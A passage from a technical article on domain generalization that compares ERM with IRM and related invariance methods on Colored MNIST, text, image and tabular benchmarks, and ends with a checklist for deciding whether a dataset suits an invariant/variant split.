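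EmBER's weights would not help on standard Colored MNIST, because an image gives almost no evidence about which environment it came from. The weighted average of the two environments' best predictions is then exactly the ERM prediction, which follows colour.

### Average risk and worst-case risk

The random-intercept model and EmBER are designed to achieve a low average loss over new environments, whereas IRM and the Salaudeen–Koyejo regulariser are designed to find a predictor that works in every permitted environment. The same predictor can be good by one standard and bad by the other.

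Suppose 90% of new environments have a colour flip rate of 0.1 and the rest have 0.9. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the last row assumes the refitting succeeds.

| Rule | β = 0.1 | β = 0.9 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow colour | 90 | 10 | 82 | 10 |
| Follow shape | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Refit colour in each environment | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

Following colour has the higher average as long as fewer than 18.75% of environments are reversed. If β were spread evenly between 0 and 1, colour would be uninformative on average, and the rule with the best average would be to follow shape. The two standards therefore conflict only when the link runs in one direction on average across environments.

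The results of published comparisons depend partly on the metric and the test environments. Salaudeen and Koyejo report that the first version of their method is competitive on average and better than the baselines in the worst environment, and they argue that averages can hide failures. Slavutsky and Blei measure average risk in their simulation, which by design puts methods that give up information to guard against rare environments at a disadvantage. Standard Colored MNIST favors such methods, because the correlation between color and label is reversed in its only test environment.

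Both standards also depend on which environments are considered. GroupDRO guards only against the worst training environment, so it still prefers colour on Colored MNIST. An average needs training environments that represent the population. With many such environments, ERM on the pooled data already estimates the best average prediction, so a random intercept or a hidden state should help mainly when environments are few or the assumed structure is correct. With only two hospitals in training, nobody can estimate how likely a link is to reverse in a third. Averaging is then hard to justify, and the remaining options are to collect data from the third hospital and refit the variant part, or to leave that part out.

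## Trying the split on real data

Colored MNIST was built with three properties that real data may lack: a stable feature, training environments in which the spurious link varies, and a test environment in which that link reverses. Invariance penalties often beat ERM by a wide margin when researchers build these properties into real text, but they seldom do when the environments differ naturally.

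### Artificial shortcuts in real text

Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, tested IRM on three tasks: whether readers found an Amazon book review helpful, which of four topics a news article covers, and whether a film description belongs to a thriller or a romance. Each dataset has roughly 90,000 to 130,000 texts. They created a shortcut in three ways:

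- Label-generated: they inserted a neutral word, such as "moon" or "sun", before common function words throughout the text. It matched the label in 70% of texts in one training environment and 90% in the other.
- Confounding: a hidden binary variable influenced the label, and a noisy copy of that variable determined the inserted word. The copy was wrong 1% of the time in one environment and 10% in the other.
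- Selection: they left the texts alone but sampled them so that some existing property, such as the length of a film description, agreed with the label in 70% and 90% of cases.

The test environment reversed the shortcut completely each time. A frozen language model, DistilBERT, turned each text into 768 numbers, and the researchers trained only a linear layer on top. ERM and IRMv1 therefore had the same features and adjustable parameters, so any difference in their results comes from the objective. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

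| Shortcut | Reviews, ERM | Reviews, IRM | News, ERM | News, IRM | Films, ERM | Films, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-generated | 11.7 | 67.2 | 41.7 | 79.8 | 14.7 | 72.8 |
| Confounding | 50.1 | 63.8 | 24.4 | 69.9 | 62.2 | 69.1 |
| Selection | 54.4 | 72.1 | 75.6 | 83.6 | 20.9 | 70.1 |

IRM did better in all nine cases, by 7 to 58 points. On held-out data that resembled the training data, it did worse in all nine, by 2 to 12 points, because it relied less on a feature that was useful there. IRM did not always ignore that feature completely. On reviews with confounding, it scored 83.3% on training-like data and 63.8% after the reversal, while a classifier that ignored the inserted word should have scored about the same on both.

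Grunenwald and colleagues also varied how much the shortcut's strength differed between the training environments while keeping its average fixed. With no difference, IRM behaved like ERM. A small difference was often enough for IRM to start discarding the shortcut, and larger differences generally helped more. Label noise hurt only ERM. On the review task with the label-generated shortcut, raising the noise from 0 to 25% reduced ERM's accuracy from 41.2% to 6.1%, while IRM's stayed near 67%.

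These results have two weaknesses. First, the researchers chose a penalty weight of 100 by comparing accuracy in the reversed environment, which amounts to oracle selection, although weights from 50 to 125 usually gave similar scores. Second, IRM did worse than ERM in parts of the same search. With confounding, ERM scored higher at every weight and noise level on all three datasets, whereas IRM scored 7 to 46 points higher in the main results. The search averaged over several shortcut strengths, which may explain the discrepancy. With a label-generated shortcut and no label noise, IRM at weight 100 scored 73.3% on news, compared with 80.7% for ERM.

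### Shortcuts that carry meaning

The word "moon" inserted into the book reviews had no natural connection to them, so Grunenwald and colleagues turned to Bias in Bios, a collection of 397,000 biographies in which gender and profession really are associated. They paired a mostly male profession with a mostly female one, then resampled the biographies so that gender was typical of the profession in 99% of cases in one training environment and 80% in the other. They reversed the pattern in the test environment.

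| Professions | ERM (%) | IRM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney or paralegal | 8.4 | 47.1 |
| Physician or nurse | 35.0 | 83.6 |
| DJ or nurse | 47.1 | 91.7 |
| DJ or paralegal | 74.9 | 81.5 |
| Mean of the five most similar pairs | 28.3 | 72.3 |
| Mean of the five least similar pairs | 58.4 | 85.3 |

IRM's mean accuracy was higher than ERM's for all ten pairs. The gain was largest for similar professions, where the rest of the biography gives weaker clues and ERM relies more on gender. But for attorneys and paralegals, IRM only raised accuracy to the level of guessing, and the gain for DJs and paralegals varied by 13 points between runs. The association between gender and profession occurs naturally in this data, but the researchers set its strength in training and then reversed it.

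Their last test used a shortcut with a meaning of its own, actors' names. ActorCorr adds these names to film reviews so that Morgan Freeman usually appears in positive reviews and Adam Sandler in negative ones. The pattern held in every case in one training environment and in 85% of cases in the other. Each test review came in three versions.

| Version of the review | ERM (%) | IRM, weight 100 (%) |
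|---|---|---|
| No name added | 75.9 | 71.6 |
| Name agrees with the label | 87.0 | 72.6 |
| Name misleads | 57.4 | 67.1 |

IRM is 9.7 points more accurate than ERM on misleading reviews and 4.3 points less accurate on unmodified ones. In a mixture of the two, it would be more accurate overall only if more than 31% of reviews were misleading. A penalty weight of 10 gave a milder compromise. Overall accuracy was 74.5%, against 73.9% for ERM, but a misleading name still lowered accuracy by 14.6 points on average, compared with 18.6 for ERM.

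### Artificial shortcuts in pictures

The results on Waterbirds and CelebA are less consistent. IRM beat ERM on both datasets in Zhou and colleagues' 2026 experiments, but did worse than ERM on Waterbirds in the 2025 GRIT experiments. Both studies used the same birds and backgrounds, so which method does better can evidently depend on the environments, networks and tuning.

Researchers also strengthen shortcuts in existing image datasets. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) uses training sets in which gender predicts blond hair for 98% of CelebA portraits and the hospital predicts the tumour label for 100% of Camelyon17 tissue images. Its test sets are balanced, so the shortcut doesn't help a model there.

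Any method that only compares environments would fail on the Camelyon17 version. If every tumour image comes from one hospital and every healthy image from another, tissue and hospital predict the label equally well on every image. Separating them requires further information, such as pairs of images that show the same tissue in the style of each hospital.

### Natural shifts in text and images

WILDS (Koh et al., 2021) is a benchmark of datasets whose environments arose naturally. For example, users of online forums write about different groups of people, and hospitals prepare tissue slides differently. According to Grunenwald and colleagues, IRM had no consistent advantage over ordinary training on WILDS. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had already found the same with DomainBed.

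A comparison by Dranker and colleagues, also from 2021, helps to explain the contrast with artificial shortcuts. They trained models to judge whether one sentence implies another. IRM helped little when the environments were natural genres of text, but it did better when they built environments that differed in how common a known bias was. Since the task was the same, the choice of environments made the difference. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a library for testing models on new mixtures of data sources, reports that IRM's benefit also depends on the sample size and on how common and how strong the spurious correlation is.

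Evidence from medicine and wildlife is thinner. In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) point out that ERM remained competitive with Stable Feature Boosting, which refits the variant part on its own predictions, when its developers tested it on a real medical dataset. Salaudeen and Koyejo's regulariser, which learns both parts and keeps one, has shown promising results on camera-trap pictures of wild animals. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim describe their method as competitive on PACS and OfficeHome, another collection of pictures in several visual styles, but it does not have the large lead there that it had on reversed digits.

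### Do causal features transfer better?

Tables of named variables allow a more direct test, because people can sort the features by hand. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, did this for 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For diabetes, where the domains are racial groups, their sets of features were the following:

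- Causal: features that almost certainly influence diabetes and that diabetes hardly influences, such as education, sex and former smoking.
- Arguably causal: the causal features, plus those where the influence is uncertain or may run both ways, such as obesity and diet.
- All: everything available, including likely effects of diabetes such as high blood pressure.

They tuned a range of models on each set of features and tested them in a new domain. In all 16 tasks, models that used all features had the highest accuracy, within the margin of error, in both the training domains and the new one. Using only causal features did not reduce the drop in accuracy between domains either. In seven tasks, the drop was significantly smaller for models that used all features.

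Five tasks contained features that were likely effects of the label. Used alone, these features predicted no better than a constant in the training domains, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain. Adding them to the causal features still improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks.

Eight tasks had enough training domains for methods such as IRM and V-REx, but no causal method beat a standard model on the arguably causal features in any of them. Invariant causal prediction found possible causes in only one of the six tasks for which Nastl and Hardt report its results.

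The small causal sets are a weakness of the comparison. For hospital mortality, Nastl and Hardt labelled five of 7,491 features as causal, and in seven of the study's 16 tasks, models restricted to causal features often predicted little more than the most common label. The comparison therefore partly measures the effect of having few features. The arguably causal sets are larger, and in 15 of the 16 tasks, the drop in accuracy for models using them was indistinguishable from the drop for models using all features.

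*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) objects that Nastl and Hardt never checked whether their causal features were stable. Several causal features were unstable, and some non-causal features were stable. On this reading, Nastl and Hardt's study shows that the assumptions behind causal prediction fail in these data, which they also conclude. One of their results supports the objection. In a task about whether students answer questions correctly, the tested skill clearly influences the answer, but models did better in the new domain without that feature. The study tests only selecting features by causal role, which is a different procedure from selecting them by stability.

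The shifts may also have been too mild. In simulations by Nastl and Hardt, causal features did better only under strong shifts. The regression example with X₁ and X₂ illustrates how strong a shift may need to be. The pooled rule has an error of 0.88 + σ²/256, and the stable rule has an error of σ². After training with σ² at 10 and 20, the stable rule does better only if σ² falls below 0.88, less than a tenth of any value seen in training.

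Reddy and colleagues repeated part of the comparison on datasets from TableShift, a benchmark of tabular data with natural shifts. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and the neural network in the table both use ERM.

| Method | Accuracy in training environments (%) | Accuracy in new environments (%) |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 85.2 | 77.0 |
| Neural network | 83.6 | 73.3 |
| GroupDRO | 78.4 | 72.3 |
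| IRM | 71.2 | 64.9 |
| V-REx | 59.7 | 63.1 |

IRM loses 6.3 points in new environments and XGBoost loses 8.2, so IRM is slightly more stable, but it starts with a much lower score. These figures are averages over five random choices of settings, which lowers the scores of methods whose results depend heavily on the penalty weight. Slides that Reddy and colleagues presented in 2026 give somewhat different numbers, with the neural network at 80.9% in new environments and IRM at 65.5%.

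### Pretraining as an alternative

A model pretrained on sketches, night photographs and images from many hospitals might not need an invariance penalty. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024) tests this idea with CLIP, a model trained on a huge collection of captioned images to give matching pictures and texts similar representations. The study divides the DomainBed images by how well CLIP's representation of each picture already matched the description of its class.

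Methods built on CLIP did well on the well-matched pictures and poorly on the rest. The best, CLIPood, came close to oracle performance on the first group but dropped significantly on the second. Much of the methods' apparent ability to handle new domains therefore came from pretraining, and fine-tuning added little that helped with pictures CLIP had represented badly.

Pretraining also makes the tests harder to interpret. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, warn that web-scale datasets cover so many domains that they may include the one meant to be unseen. If the pretraining data included sketches, a good score on sketches doesn't show that the model can handle a new domain.

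Pretraining on many domains does not stop a classifier from using a shortcut in its training data. A linear ERM classifier on top of pretrained DistilBERT was only 11.7% accurate on book reviews when the link between the inserted word and the label reversed. DistilBERT's representation contained both the meaning of the review and the inserted word, and ERM weighted them by how useful they were in training. Pretraining can thus help with pictures that look different, but the training objective has to handle a changing link between a feature and the label.

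Large pretrained models also learn shortcuts. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), the best vision-language model scored 37.9% on questions that test for reliance on spurious correlations across many everyday situations. Newer models may do better, but this result is clear evidence that making models larger had not removed the problem by mid-2025.

### When a hidden cause changes between environments

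Reddy and colleagues offer a reason why ERM with all features does so well. A hidden variable U may influence both the input and the label, and its distribution may differ between environments. The best prediction then also differs between environments, so discarding everything that varies can be a mistake.

Suppose that sicker patients receive a higher dose of a drug. Severity U is 0 for everyone in one hospital and 10 for everyone in another. The dose is X = U plus individual variation with variance 1, and a recovery score is Y = X − 3U. Within each hospital, one more unit of the drug raises the score by 1. If both hospitals supply equally many patients, the slope in the pooled data is

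Cov(X, Y) / Var(X) = (26 − 3 · 25) / 26 = −1.9,

so the drug appears to do harm. IRM cannot repair this with dose as the only input. The mean score at a given dose differs between the hospitals, and even a constant prediction fails, because the average score is 0 in one hospital and −20 in the other.

Information about the environment solves the problem. The average dose in a hospital equals its severity, so the rule

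Ŷ = X − 3 · (average dose in this hospital)

is exact in both. In a third hospital with severity 5, it needs only a sample of doses, without any recovery scores, to predict correctly. Reddy and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation. A regression on X alone learned a slope with the wrong sign, and IRM, V-REx and GroupDRO behaved similarly. Adding summary statistics of X for each environment recovered the right direction, and adding a variable that reflected U improved the predictions further.

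The example also shows why non-causal features can help. A record of a patient's days in intensive care might not affect recovery, but it would reveal severity. Unlike a model restricted to causal features, ERM with all features can use such proxies for the hidden cause. In a split representation, the average dose belongs in the variant part, and the best predictor uses it.

Reddy and colleagues go further and derive a general formula. For a prediction Ŷ based on a representation Φ(X), with E standing for the environment, they write

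I(Y; Ŷ) = I(Φ(X); Y | E) − I(Φ(X); Y | Ŷ).

The first term on the right is the information about the label that the representation contains within an environment, and the second is the information that the prediction doesn't use. On this account, good predictions come from learning the relations specific to each environment. The assumptions are that a hidden variable affects both input and label, and that influence between input and label runs in only one direction.

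The formula does not hold in general under those assumptions. One counterexample has two hospitals of equal size, where 10% and 90% of patients have a hidden condition. A test result and an outcome each match the condition in 90% of patients, and the test result has a negligible effect on the outcome. Using the test result as the prediction makes the last term zero, so the formula requires the test result to carry as much information about the outcome in the pooled data as within each hospital. It carries 0.32 bits in the pooled data but only 0.09 bits within each hospital. The proof infers from the causal graph that fixing the label must increase the information that the representation carries about the environment, but the graph only shows where dependence can arise and can't establish that it increases.

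Their measurements on real data are doubtful too. For food stamps, they estimate that the environment carries 2.12 units of information about the label once the features are known, but a yes-or-no label can hold at most one bit. They also treat simultaneous shifts in inputs and labels as a sign of hidden confounding, although separate changes in each could produce the same pattern. The dose example does not depend on any of this. Hidden causes remain a plausible explanation for ERM's success on tabular data, but there is no good evidence yet of how much of that success they explain.

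Grunenwald and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion about text. Their confounded datasets kept the hidden variable equally common in every environment and changed only its noisy copy, so a stable predictor existed. If the hidden variable itself becomes more common, the best prediction from observed features can change even though the variable's influence on the label does not. IRM can then succeed only if the text contains enough stable information that does not depend on the copy. Grunenwald and colleagues expect IRM to fail if the hidden variable's influence on the label also varies.

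Jalaldoust and Bareinboim look for a weaker kind of stability. They imagine a panel whose members answer moral questions, such as whether to test a risky drug on a volunteer. A given person would answer the same way in any panel, but panels attract different people. The prediction for a question x is

P(y | x) = Σᵤ P(u | x) · P(y | x, u),

where u stands for the respondent's values. IRM's condition would generally require both factors to stay the same, whereas Jalaldoust and Bareinboim require it only of the second. The data do not determine how to separate the factors, so their method trains against a range of plausible separations instead of picking one.

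### Benchmarks that never posed the problem

Defenders of invariance also question the benchmarks behind the results on natural data. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that many popular benchmarks contain no shift that would lower a model's accuracy for using spurious features. A model that uses every correlation then does best on the test data as well, so the benchmark cannot show any benefit from removing spurious features.

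The warning sign is a pattern called accuracy on the line: across many models, higher accuracy in the training environments goes with higher accuracy in the test environment. The two-bit model shows when it appears. For models that recognise every digit and follow shape in a share q of its conflicts with colour, accuracy at a colour flip rate of β is

(1 − β) + (β − 0.25) · q.

In the pooled training data, where β is 0.15, accuracy falls as q rises. The next table shows what happens at test.

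| β in the test environment | Follows colour (%) | Follows shape (%) | Training and test accuracy across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80 | 75 | rise together |
| 0.25 | 75 | 75 | unrelated |
| 0.5 | 50 | 75 | move in opposite directions |
| 0.9 | 10 | 75 | move in opposite directions |

At β = 0.2, the colour link is weaker than in training, but a model that ignores colour still scores lower than one that uses it. The test can expose reliance on colour only when β exceeds 0.25. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* similarly states that, in general, the non-causal correlation must reverse or become weak enough at test time.

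Salaudeen and colleagues audited datasets from DomainBed and WILDS and found that most show accuracy on the line. Real models also differ in how well they recognise the stable feature. Better recognition raises both in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy, which could hide some reliance on a shortcut. But where the pattern is strong, a benchmark is poorly suited to testing the benefits of an invariance penalty, and ERM's success there is not evidence against the method.

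Nastl and Hardt's tabular study fits this description, since using all features gave the best accuracy in both old and new domains. They anticipated the point and argued that anyone who recommends causal methods should produce real datasets on which those methods work. Salaudeen and colleagues list a few suitable datasets, and the 2026 version of *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* recommends looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that abruptly change which features occur together.

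The critique explains why ERM won on these benchmarks, but not how often harmful reversals happen in practice. If researchers collect data from many real sources and nearly always find accuracy on the line, such reversals may be rare, or averages may conceal them. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that learned to detect collapsed lungs from X-rays, many of which showed a chest tube that doctors had inserted after the diagnosis. A model that looks for the tube could miss untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

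Such patients may be a small part of the test set. In the two-bit environment with β = 0.2, a model that follows colour is 80% accurate overall but always wrong on the fifth of images whose colour misleads. A model that follows shape is still 75% accurate on those images. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a method called OODSelect to search for such groups in widely used benchmarks. It reports coherent groups of test examples in which models with higher training accuracy did worse, and these groups sometimes made up more than half of the test set.

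Such a group is easy to find when researchers choose examples according to which models get them wrong. MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* reports that the researchers set aside the examples that models most often misclassified, to avoid mistaking difficult cases for misleading ones. A group that makes sense to an expert, such as untreated patients, is also stronger evidence than an arbitrary list of images, because it gives the researcher a specific feature to test and a reason to expect the same failure elsewhere.

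### Deciding whether a dataset suits a split

The following procedure puts the cheap checks first, because several of them can show that a split is unnecessary or impossible.

1. Look for a record of where, when or how someone collected each example. Reserve one whole environment for choosing settings and another for the final test. Since an invariance penalty needs at least two environments for training, this takes four in total. With fewer, a researcher can train the model but has no sound way to choose the penalty weight.
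2. Train ERM on all available features, with a pretrained encoder if a suitable one exists, and tune it as carefully as any rival. Then train a second model on labelled data from the environment reserved for choosing settings, and compare the two on held-out examples from there. If that environment has plenty of data, the difference is roughly the most that better transfer could gain. If it is small, keep ERM.
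3. Check whether a link changes. Compare the mean label at the same ERM score across the training environments, and use the diversity diagnostic to see which features vary. Differences in the share of each label can also produce a mismatch, so compare those first. If nothing changes beyond sampling error, a penalty has nothing to act on, even if experts expect the link to change later. Collect a more varied environment, or make pairs of examples that differ only in the suspected feature.
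4. Name a plausible stable feature and try it alone, for instance by cropping pictures to the animal or deleting names and pronouns from biographies. Its predictions should beat the most common label, and the label frequencies at each score should agree across environments. If no feature passes, a hidden cause may be changing. Measuring that cause, or refitting the model in each environment, is then more promising than discarding what varies.
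5. Estimate how far the link could move in use. Dropping the feature pays only above some share of misleading cases, such as 25% for the coloured digits and about 31% for the film reviews. A lower threshold is reasonable if errors on the misleading cases are especially costly, as with untreated lung patients.
6. Train the split with several penalty weights, including 0, and choose among them on the reserved environment. Adopt it only if it beats ERM in the untouched test environment by more than the results vary between repeated searches. Give the classifier access to the variant part only if new environments will supply the data needed to refit it.
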